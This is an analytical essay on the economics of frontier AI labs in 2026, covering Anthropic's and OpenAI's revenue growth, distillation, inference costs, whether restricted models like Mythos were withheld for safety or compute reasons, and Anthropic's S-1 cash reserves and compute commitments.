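Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, revised from an initial 45 percent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It had grown about 144 percent in the quarter before. Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, argued that revenue had barely grown between July and September. The reported figures are roughly consistent with this. Annualised revenue of $65 billion in July means about $5.4 billion for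 that month, which leaves $11.6 billion for August and September together. That implies growth of 4 or 5 percent a month, down from about 18 percent a month between May and July.

The weaker models that Mowshowitz blames for the slowdown include three successive versions of Opus, the tier below Fable, that users disliked. Some customers also worried about how long Anthropic kept data from their use of Fable. The timing gives this explanation some support, because growth faded in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Astra, which Mowshowitz also mentions, can't have contributed much. It went on sale on 3 September, and if Anthropic's customers switch about as quickly as OpenRouter's, most of its effect would have come after the quarter ended.

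OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in the same quarter, to $10 billion, according to Yang (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. The two companies grew at about the same rate, so customers do not appear to have moved in large numbers from one to the other. But Anthropic had been growing much faster than OpenAI in the spring, and that advantage disappeared over the summer.

Lower prices explain a small part of the slowdown. Nolan reports that contract discounts and price cuts on new models took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been around 52 percent.

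Some people blame the season, saying businesses use less AI in the summer. Anthropic's past revenue shows no sign of this. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, more than in the whole first half of that year, but growth that fast could have hidden a sizeable summer dip.

A shortage of computing capacity is a more serious alternative explanation for Anthropic's slower growth. Anthropic was buying capacity on short-term deals that cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Companies do that when they urgently need machines, and without more machines they can't serve more customers, however good their model is. But if Anthropic had more demand than it could meet, it would have had little reason to cut prices. Model quality probably did slow its growth somewhat, though nobody has separated that effect from the others. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again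 in the fourth quarter.

In April, Axios relayed a report that OpenAI had missed its internal targets for revenue and users some months earlier. Google's Gemini models had outperformed OpenAI's by then, and Anthropic later overtook OpenAI in revenue from businesses.

*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below what the company had expected. The shortfall was around $1 billion a month. GPT-6.2's weakness probably cost OpenAI less than that, because internal targets tend to be ambitious and the model's poor reception was only part of the reported explanation. Even a third of that $1 billion would match the ten points of growth in the Anthropic example.

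OpenAI was selling its newest model throughout this stall. Releasing a new model does not guarantee revenue, because customers may prefer the alternatives.

### When the second-best model is good enough

Customers compare a model with what they can buy elsewhere, so a lab that is far enough ahead could withhold its best model and still sell the best one on the market. One early tester of GPT-6.2, quoted by Forlini, did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, even though Opus 5.5 is not Anthropic's top model.

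Much work does not need the best model, as Fable's small share of spending on Anthropic's models suggests. Mozilla estimates that either an open or a closed model can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could handle many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth.

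If a second-best model is good enough for a customer, a cheap open-weight model may soon be good enough too, which makes this evidence less reassuring for labs. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one technology company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Customers with bills that large have a strong reason to look for cheaper models, and a lab that no longer sells the best model would find it harder to justify its price.

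Many buyers will pay for quality, however. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, found that people used expensive models heavily when they were clearly better or more trusted, while hobbyists and developers running routine jobs chose cheap ones. A lab that withheld its best model would keep much of the routine business for a while, at falling prices, but would risk losing the demanding customers who pay the most.

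Withholding might also make some customers less likely to leave. Many companies use Claude or GPT through independent applications such as the coding tool Cursor, which let them swap one model for another without retraining staff. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) points out that developers struggle to build such applications around a model they cannot use. Some customers may then turn to the lab's own tools, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, but they gain from moving only if the lab offers the withheld model through those tools rather than keeping it entirely to itself.

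### What rivals gain from distillation

Anthropic complained in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had run "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil its models, and OpenAI has made similar complaints. The surest defence is to deny access to anyone who might distil the model. If distillation greatly shortens a lab's lead, selling the best model now reduces later revenue, which offsets part of what the lab earns from the sales. The formula above would then overstate the cost of a delay.

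Nobody seems to have measured how much distillation shortens a lab's lead. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), which proposes a defence against it, asserts that anyone with API access can reproduce a substantial part of a frontier model's capability for a fraction of the original training cost. The paper states this as background and does not test it.

Results from experiments on smaller models are more mixed. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes training small models on the written-out reasoning of larger ones, which improved the small models in most set-ups. When one teacher was much better than another at a task, its students generally did better too, which suggests that rivals would learn more from a lab's best model than from its second best. But distillation helped little on three reasoning tasks, including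 spotting formal fallacies, and on the fallacy task even a much stronger teacher gave no consistent advantage. These teachers were far weaker than a frontier model, so the results are better evidence about the method than about how much a rival could gain today.

The gap between open and closed models is an indirect test of whether open-weight developers depend on distillation. If they do, the gap should widen while labs withhold their best models and narrow once those models go on sale. On Epoch AI's index, the gap averaged eight points in early 2026. By 1 September, two months after Fable 5 returned to the market, it had fallen to five, according to Mozilla. Distillation could explain the drop, but so could the normal release cycle, since the gap is always smallest just before a new round of closed models and Raschka dates the release of Fable 5.1 to 1 September.

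The best Chinese open-weight model is also about three months ahead of the best American one, according to Raschka's figures. Distillation may explain some of that lead. But Ergo was Amazon's first open model, and inexperience could easily account for a gap of this size.

Even if distillation matters a great deal, withholding a model protects revenue only indirectly. The withheld model may stay further ahead of imitators, but customers cannot buy it. The lab's sales benefit only if imitators slow down enough for its older model to stay competitive for longer. Closed competitors such as OpenAI and Google, which have taken Anthropic's customers before, would probably keep releasing models at the same pace.

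## Are the largest models too costly to sell widely?

A lab gives up little by withholding a model it could not have sold at a profit. Some critics suspect that labs hold back their largest models because selling them would be unprofitable, and that safety is the more flattering explanation. Testing that suspicion requires knowing how much an answer costs to produce and how much the lab could have earned by using the same machines for something else.

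### What sets the cost of an answer

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses. Using ten times as many parameters therefore takes about ten times the arithmetic. Many large models reduce the arithmetic with a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of the parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token.

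The chip must also fetch the parameters from memory before it can calculate with them, and fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore process many customers' requests together in a batch, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, expresses the cost in a formula, which in its simplest form is:

**Chip time per token = the larger of (size of parameters in memory ÷ (memory speed × requests in the batch)) and (2 × number of parameters ÷ arithmetic speed)**

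Take Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its 70 billion parameters occupy 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 2.5 terabytes a second in practice, so reading them all takes 57 thousandths of a second. At Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour, serving one customer at a time would cost about $31 per million tokens. With 280 requests in the batch, the cost falls to 11 cents. Beyond that point the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and a larger batch only makes everyone wait. (The model needs more than one H100, but splitting it between chips barely changes the sum, apart from the time they spend communicating.)

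*Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) describes the same effect in a model's final layer, where a batch of 256 requests cuts each request's share of the memory reading by a factor of about 256. A model with few users can therefore cost far more per token than a popular one. This could make gated access expensive, although a lab whose staff run many AI agents can probably fill its batches easily.

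Real services cost more than 11 cents. Erdil's full model, which includes communication between chips, puts the cost for Llama 3 70B at about 70 cents, because providers use smaller batches to give customers the quick replies they want. At that cost, the chips do only about 17 percent of the arithmetic they could. Anthropic sells customers the same trade-off, with a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Chips use much more of their capacity when they process a customer's input, because they can work on all of its tokens at once. This is one reason input costs less than output.

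Long conversations cost more because the chip has to reread a stored record of the conversation for each new token. Every request has its own record, so batching does not spread this cost. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that rereading 100,000 tokens of context adds about $6 per million output tokens. Hidden reasoning also raises the cost by adding output tokens. A model that writes 9,500 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer produces 20 times as many tokens as the answer alone. Customers who pay by the token normally pay for the reasoning, but the lab bears the cost under a flat subscription.

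Larger models cost more to run, but how much more depends heavily on the set-up. Llama 3.1 405B has 5.8 times as many parameters as the 70B model. Erdil calculates that it costs 4.9 times as much per token at 8-bit precision, but about 13 times as much at 16-bit precision.

A lab can also make a model cheaper to run after training it. Storing the 70B model's parameters at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision cuts its running cost by two thirds, though this can reduce quality. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check at once, roughly doubles the 405B model's speed at about the same cost per token. Labs do not publish the sizes of their top models and now use newer chips, so Erdil's ratios are a better guide to their costs than his dollar amounts.

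### What else the chip could earn

A lab with idle chips gains by running a large model at any price that covers the electricity. A lab without idle chips has to take them from another use and give up whatever that use would have earned, which economists call the opportunity cost. *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, a Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, gives the example of Microsoft, which missed investors' expectations for its cloud business after using scarce chips for its own products. Microsoft's finance chief said that cloud growth would have been above 40 percent if the business had received all the chips that came online over two quarters.

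A lab can sell a large model at a profit and still earn less than it would by using the same hardware to run a smaller one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of hardware costs $15 and produces either 1 million tokens of the large model or 6 million tokens of the smaller one. If the smaller model sells for $10 per million tokens, the hour brings in $60. At $40 per million, the large model would bring in $40, which is well above the $15 cost but $20 less than the smaller model would bring in. The large model earns more only if it sells for more than $60 per million tokens, six times the smaller model's price. If customers would buy only 3 million of the smaller model's 6 million tokens, that threshold would fall to $30.

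Some buyers would pay more than six times the price, because they care about the cost of a finished task. At $70 per million tokens, a task that uses a million tokens costs $60 more on the large model. If the smaller model completes half of such tasks and the large one completes 90 percent, the large model is cheaper overall whenever a failure costs the customer more than $150, which pays for little of an engineer's time. Customers may also have jobs that the smaller model cannot do at all, such as finding a flaw that every other tool has missed.

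A large model may also need fewer tokens. If it finishes the task in a third as many, an hour of hardware completes half as many tasks as it would with the smaller model, so the lab only has to charge twice as much per task to earn the same. Anthropic made a similar case for Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), arguing that the model's better performance gave customers a "lower overall cost per task" even though its tokens cost twice as much as those of the Opus models.

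*GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) judged that OpenAI's larger model was most likely to justify its higher price on long coding projects and tasks that involve operating software. The smaller model was the better buy for chat, summaries and routine coding. A lab short of chips may therefore do best by selling its largest model to a few customers at a high price. From outside, that looks much like restricting access for safety reasons.

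### What labs charge for their largest models

OpenAI has withdrawn one very large model from sale. It launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5 might vanish from the API, leaving developers in limbo* reports that OpenAI attributed the high cost to the model's size and computing needs, and that the company warned from the start that it might not keep the model in the API. In April, OpenAI told developers that API access would end on 14 July. According to the notice as posted in its developer forum, the company had to balance support for current models with "the development of next-generation models".

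An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that individual ChatGPT users would keep access to GPT-4.5, but users in the developer forum reported that it disappeared from ChatGPT too after GPT-5 came out. One of them paraphrased Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, as saying that the company needed its processors back. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the official notice, which did not mention safety.

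GPT-4.5 also had strong competition from OpenAI's other models. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* recommends GPT-4.1 or the reasoning model o3 for most uses, and both cost $2 per million input tokens. Few customers had a reason to pay 37 times as much. The withdrawal shows that a large model can be too expensive for what it adds, but customers might still pay a high price for a model that was clearly the best.

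Labs have since charged much smaller premiums. The table compares the input prices of their largest models with those of cheaper models from the same company.

| Largest model | Input price per million tokens | Cheaper model and its input price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | $75 | GPT-4o, $2.50 | 30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026, gated) | $25 | Claude Opus, $5 | 5 |
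| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | $10 | Claude Opus, $5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | $10 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $4 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | $8 | GPT-6.1 Sol, $2 | 4 |

None of the 2026 models reaches the sixfold premium in the example. If these models use six times as much hardware per token as the cheaper ones, a lab short of chips loses money by selling them, unless they also finish tasks in far fewer tokens. The true hardware ratio may well be lower, and outsiders cannot infer it from prices, because competition also affects prices.

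On 9 November, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8 for input and $40 for output, 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes professional customers as quick to switch to a cheaper model if it performs as well. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices as Fable 5.2 (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). The two companies have different models and chips, so their costs are unlikely to be identical.

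Both companies also direct everyday work to smaller models. Forlini notes that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for daily tasks and Fable for the most ambitious technical work. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6.1 Sol as a cheaper alternative to Astra for complex coding and professional work. This saves customers money and leaves more chips free for jobs that need the larger model.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that it can serve its models for much less than it charges. In June, before the S-1 became public, Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, estimated the company's gross margin at about 44 percent, with perhaps 15 to 25 percent on high-volume API customers. The overall estimate counted all compute spending, including research and training, as a cost of sales. By the S-1 figures cited earlier, serving customers directly took only about 15 cents of each dollar of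 revenue in the first half of the year. Nearly all of that revenue came from models smaller than Fable, but even if Fable cost three times as much to serve relative to its price, Anthropic would keep 55 cents of each dollar. A shortage of chips is thus a more plausible obstacle to selling the largest models than the cost of running them.

### Selling a smaller copy

A lab can avoid most of the cost of serving a large model by keeping it inside the company, distilling it into a smaller model and selling that one. In its complaint about Chinese labs distilling its models, Anthropic wrote that frontier labs "routinely distill their own models to create smaller, cheaper versions".

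Distillation is attractive because the lab runs the expensive model only once for each training example. Suppose the teacher in the earlier example has to write 100 billion tokens of training material. At 1 million tokens an hour, this takes 100,000 hours of hardware time, which could have earned $6 million serving the smaller model. Training the student adds to the cost, but every answer the lab sells afterward comes from the cheaper model.

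Labs disclose little about which products they distill from larger models. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that Mythos Preview is "used heavily within Anthropic for coding, data generation ...". Generated data can help train a smaller model, but it has other uses, such as building tests. The report does not identify any product as a distilled version of Mythos.

DeepSeek has published unusually clear figures on how much ability is lost when a smaller "student" model is trained on a larger model's outputs. In January 2025 it released a reasoning model, R1, and several students trained this way. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems from a demanding American mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, one with 7 billion solved 55.5 percent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent. The 32-billion-parameter student's score was relatively close to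 R1's, and it needs much less memory. But it doesn't need much less computation, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The 7-billion-parameter student was far cheaper to run than R1 but scored about 30 percent lower.

These students began as existing open-weight models, and competition mathematics suits this kind of training because it has clear answers. A lab might get better results with a student it designed for the purpose, or worse results on long, open-ended projects. A student that keeps most of its teacher's ability can still sell well if the teacher is far ahead of every rival, but a small loss may put it behind if rivals sell models as strong as the teacher.

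### Cost or safety?

Critics questioned Anthropic's motives as soon as it announced Mythos Preview. That day, *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026), an investment newsletter, argued that the company had built a model it could not afford to run and that the main constraint was hardware. A month later, *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that such accusations had grown louder. Claude had been unreliable under heavy demand, and some outside analysts thought Mythos was less of an advance than Anthropic had suggested.

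Thompson was more moderate. He thought the security threat was real, or soon would be, and supported giving defenders early access. But he pointed out that Anthropic was already short of computing power and that a wide release would have made the shortage much worse, especially if it had included subscribers who do not pay per use. Restricting the model also made it harder for competitors to distil. In his later essay *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, he sympathised with people who see the company's warnings as marketing, since it released Fable only two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public.

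In a note to its investors, OpenAI cited a report in which Thompson suggested that limited computing power may have influenced Anthropic's decision, according to a Bloomberg article in The Edge Singapore. OpenAI also boasted in the note that it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic, so the note is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* relays a report that the US government rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, and that officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

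Lee reports, however, that Anthropic described its motive as purely safety. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, in response to the report about the government's concerns, that "Compute is not a constraint". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that withholding Mythos hurt the company commercially. He has also acknowledged that Anthropic had not planned for its growth in early 2026, when its revenue was growing at a pace that would have multiplied it 80 times in a year. The spokesperson may have meant only that Anthropic had enough compute for the additional companies, which would be consistent with having too little to sell Mythos to everyone.

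In March, before the dispute began, a misconfigured website exposed drafts of Anthropic's announcement. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes passages in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic also warned in the drafts that the model was far ahead of others at hacking, and planned a slow release starting with security testers. Anthropic called them early drafts, but it wrote them before it had critics to answer, so they are better evidence of its motives than its later statements. They suggest that cost and safety each gave the company a reason to wait.

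The June release does not show which reason mattered more. Anthropic had spent the spring building safeguards, as it said it would. It was also gaining computing capacity, including more than 220,000 processors leased from SpaceX at a rate that was discounted until July, according to Rolfes. Mythos 5 was at least as capable as the preview in most uses and cost 60 percent less. Efficiency improvements could explain much of the price cut, but Anthropic may also have set the preview's price high to limit demand.

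When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to limit subscribers' access until it had "sufficient capacity". API customers kept access to the same model with the same safeguards, so safety cannot explain why Anthropic treated the two groups differently. By November, only vetted organisations could buy Mythos 5.2. Running costs cannot explain that restriction, because Mythos 5.2 shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2 and presumably cost about as much to run.

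In April, Anthropic restricted a model that was both expensive to run and unusually good at hacking. If it had only wanted to save chips, it could have sold access to anyone at $125 per million output tokens and raised the price until demand fell. It instead chose customers by their role in protecting software, which fits a safety motive better, though this also kept the model away from anyone likely to distil it. An outsider would need internal records to distinguish the motives further, including how many chips were free that month and whether managers had considered a high-priced public release. The motive matters for later models because a lab that withholds a model only to save chips will release it when more chips arrive, whether or not its safeguards are ready.

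## How do computing contracts and cash reserves limit the choice?

A lab that loses customers after withholding a model must still pay for the computing capacity it has ordered. How long it can keep paying depends on its cash, its other costs and the dates in its contracts. Anthropic gave figures for all of these in its S-1 of 26 October 2026 and its November amendments.

### What Anthropic earned and spent

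Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the company's S-1 filing, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. In the year to that quarter, its spending on computing quadrupled while its revenue grew almost fifteenfold. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, its first in the six quarters the filing covers.

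Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. The company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion spent on costly short-term computing deals and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The donation charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But computing costs had risen to 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

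The net loss for the first half of the year was much larger, at $80.7 billion. Nearly all of it comes from an accounting rule about convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 1 percent of its shares. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company records the extra $2 billion as a loss without paying anyone. Anthropic's value rose steeply in early 2026, and Parekh attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to notes and similar instruments. Another $8.8 billion came from revaluing its agreements to sell notes in future. The rise in value is a cost to the other shareholders, who end up owning less of the company, but it does not affect whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

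Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The business generated only $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, while investors and lenders put in $110.8 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a lower balance of $122 billion, but the higher figure fits better with the $131.9 billion Anthropic reported for the end of September.

Anthropic has since raised $81.3 billion in an initial public offering, which grew to $93.5 billion when the banks running it used their option to buy more shares. Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of that, and the company received $91.6 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It raised a further $26.0 billion by selling shares privately to seven chip and cloud companies. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

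Added to the September balance, this gives Anthropic about $249 billion. However, $12.5 billion of the new money came from share purchases by Google and AMD that counted towards financing they had already agreed to provide, up to a limit and under certain conditions.

### How much has Anthropic promised to pay?

News reports have given very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, mostly because they count different contracts.

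| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | The non-cancellable 70 percent of seven contracts worth $630 billion | Tully |
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing, without chip leases | Kahn |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and chip leases | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | Commitments to all computing partners in the October filing | Parekh |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 10 November | EconoTimes |

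Two estimates in the middle of the range, Kahn's $475 billion and the $630 billion that Tully started from, are easy to reconcile. Parekh lists about $161 billion of five-year leases, arranged through the chip company Broadcom, for systems built on Google's AI chips. Adding these to Kahn's figure gives about $636 billion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the newest and most complete total. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion, including that first year, before the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. About half of the total therefore does not affect whether Anthropic can pay its bills this decade.

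Much of the total is take-or-pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. Microsoft's terms are slightly looser, since Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered.

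Other contracts are easier to leave. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of an earlier $895.4 billion total either came with termination rights or depended on conditions that suppliers or Anthropic had yet to meet. The remaining amount, roughly $680 billion or 76 percent, had neither. In one of the most flexible deals, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, but either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted by Willison, 2026). If Anthropic gave notice, it would pay about $3.75 billion more, compared with more than $30 billion if it stayed to the end.

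In December 2025, Amodei said that ordering capacity so far ahead is risky because a lab that orders too little will lose customers, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay. He said that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible. That leaves some room for disappointing sales, but he did not say whether the scenario allowed for Anthropic withholding its best model. According to Kahn, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

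The contracts may also give Anthropic a stronger reason to release its best model. Once the new capacity arrives, the company may have spare chips that it must pay for anyway, so almost any sale would bring in extra cash. But Anthropic could also use those chips to run a withheld model for research at little extra cost.

### Three cases over five years

With a payment schedule and a cash balance, it is possible to estimate how long Anthropic could last if it withheld its newest models for years. The calculation runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2031. It starts with the $249 billion and applies the same sum each year:

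**Change in cash = revenue − other costs − payments on computing contracts**

The payments are $70.7 billion in the first year. Anthropic has given only a total for the payments from then until the end of 2030. That total works out at $380.9 billion, or an average of $117 billion a year. The cases assume that Anthropic pays at this average rate throughout and continues to do so in 2031.

This scenario assumes that other costs, such as staff, marketing and partner fees, equal 30 percent of revenue. In the third quarter they were about 33 percent, excluding the donation charge but including some pay in shares. If revenue falls, these costs stay at their previous dollar amount. The scenario also assumes that Anthropic keeps all its existing computing contracts, buys no additional computing, pays no tax, earns no interest, borrows nothing and sells no more shares.

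The cases differ only in revenue. In one, revenue grows by 20 percent a year from the third quarter's annual pace of $67.8 billion, even without the newest model. That is slow for a company whose revenue grew by 47 percent in a single quarter. In another, revenue stays at $67.8 billion. In the worst case, it immediately halves to $33.9 billion and stays there. The table shows the cash left on 30 September of each year, in billions of dollars.

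| Revenue | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 20 percent a year | 235 | 186 | 151 | 132 | 133 |
| Stays level | 226 | 156 | 86 | 17 | Gone by the end of 2030 |
| Halves | 192 | 88 | Gone by August 2029 | – | – |

Anthropic can therefore survive a long period of slow growth. Revenue growth of just 7 percent a year would barely get it through the five years, leaving it with almost no cash and many years of payments to come. If revenue stays flat, the cash lasts a little over four years. That result depends little on the assumption that payments are spread evenly, because the cash runs out almost exactly when the period covered by the company's own total ends.

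Even the most expensive three-month delay estimated earlier, in which rivals kept all of the lost business for another year, would cost only $4.9 billion in gross profit, or about 2 percent of the cash.

Halved revenue is an extreme but conceivable case, because a typical frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its market share within twelve weeks. Anthropic's revenue would fall that far only if the market also stopped growing so quickly, or if large companies turned out to switch models as easily as independent developers.

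Several of the assumptions are too harsh. Anthropic would surely cancel what it could. If it could cancel 24 percent of the payments after the first year, the same proportion as in the contracts overall, it would have $59 billion left at the end of the five years with level revenue, and its cash would last until April 2030 with halved revenue. The cases also leave out the $14.8 billion of unused bank credit the company had in September.

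Anthropic could also postpone some of its rent for chips, because Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Using the full amount would keep the company going for about five more months if revenue halved, or seven if it stayed level. Broadcom adds the notes' 9 percent interest to the debt instead of collecting it, so $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.3 billion after three years. The rate is 13 percent on notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period.

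Google still has about $10 billion of financing to provide to Anthropic, but Rijo reports that Google can make its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic has kept confidential. If withholding a model caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose sales and Google's financing at the same time.

The cases are too optimistic because they leave out some computing that Anthropic may have to pay for. Sean notes that the company's deal with Google includes more computing for 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, and that Anthropic left this out of its table of obligations. If Anthropic had to pay for this computing and its revenue stayed level, it would run out of cash at the end of 2029, about a year sooner.

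Once the annual payments reach $117 billion, Anthropic will need about $167 billion a year in revenue to cover them and its other costs, two and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its reserves could cover a shortfall for several years, but the contracts make sense only if it eventually sells far more than it does now. It would also have to raise more money or renegotiate the contracts long before its cash ran out.

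### OpenAI's thinner cushion

OpenAI had a much larger gap between revenue and costs in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for that year, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so it spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Its operating loss was $20.9 billion and its net loss was $60.4 billion. The difference appears to come largely from the same kind of revaluation as Anthropic's.

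About half of OpenAI's costs were payments to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing and owns part of the company. As customers, Microsoft and the Japanese investor SoftBank together provided about 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI has grown since then, to annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, but its computing bill has been roughly tripling each year. If the roughly $17 billion it paid Microsoft in 2025 tripled this year, those payments alone would come to about $51 billion. This estimate is crude because not all of that money was for computing and OpenAI now has other suppliers, but it suggests that OpenAI has no large surplus to fall back on.

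OpenAI's cash reserves come from investors. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that the company raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. The $122 billion would cover nearly six years of operating losses at the 2025 rate, or about three and a half years if losses were two thirds higher.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to assess because the company has not published a prospectus. In November 2025, Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Outsiders do not know how much of that sum is binding, what the company has since changed or when the payments fall due, so they cannot repeat the calculation above for OpenAI. If Altman's figure is still roughly right, the payments would average about $175 billion a year, 50% more than Anthropic's, and OpenAI has less revenue to meet them.

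OpenAI could probably afford a short delay. The 13-day restriction on GPT-5.6 cost it at most a few hundred million dollars, by the estimate given earlier. But if OpenAI went without its best model for a long period, it would need new investment sooner than Anthropic would, and OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public.

### Google and Meta have other income

Google and Meta do not need to sell AI models to pay for them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of $132 billion on revenue of $403 billion in 2025, and Meta made $60 billion on $201 billion. Most of this money came from advertising. Both companies spend heavily on data centres, but they can also use the buildings and many of the chips to rank search results, choose advertisements and recommend videos.

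Meta has the least to lose by withholding a model from outside customers, because it can still profit from using the model to improve its advertising and apps. Google sells more access to its models, through subscriptions and its cloud business, so it would lose some sales. The larger danger is that people would stop using its search engine if a rival's chatbot gave better answers. Google would have to keep its public products good enough to prevent that, as it learned after holding back LaMDA.

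Google would also recover some of its losses through Anthropic. If customers left Gemini for Claude, Anthropic would need more computing power, much of which it buys from Google. Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic's shares, according to Zinner's figures. Anthropic has no comparable stake in a competitor that would gain if Anthropic withheld a model.

This difference in income makes it harder for a specialised lab to withhold a model on its own. Google can keep selling a comparable model at a low price for years, even at a loss, while the specialised lab uses up its cash. Google's profits would also let it stop selling its best model for years, but they give it no particular reason to do so.

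### Who loses if a lab cannot pay?

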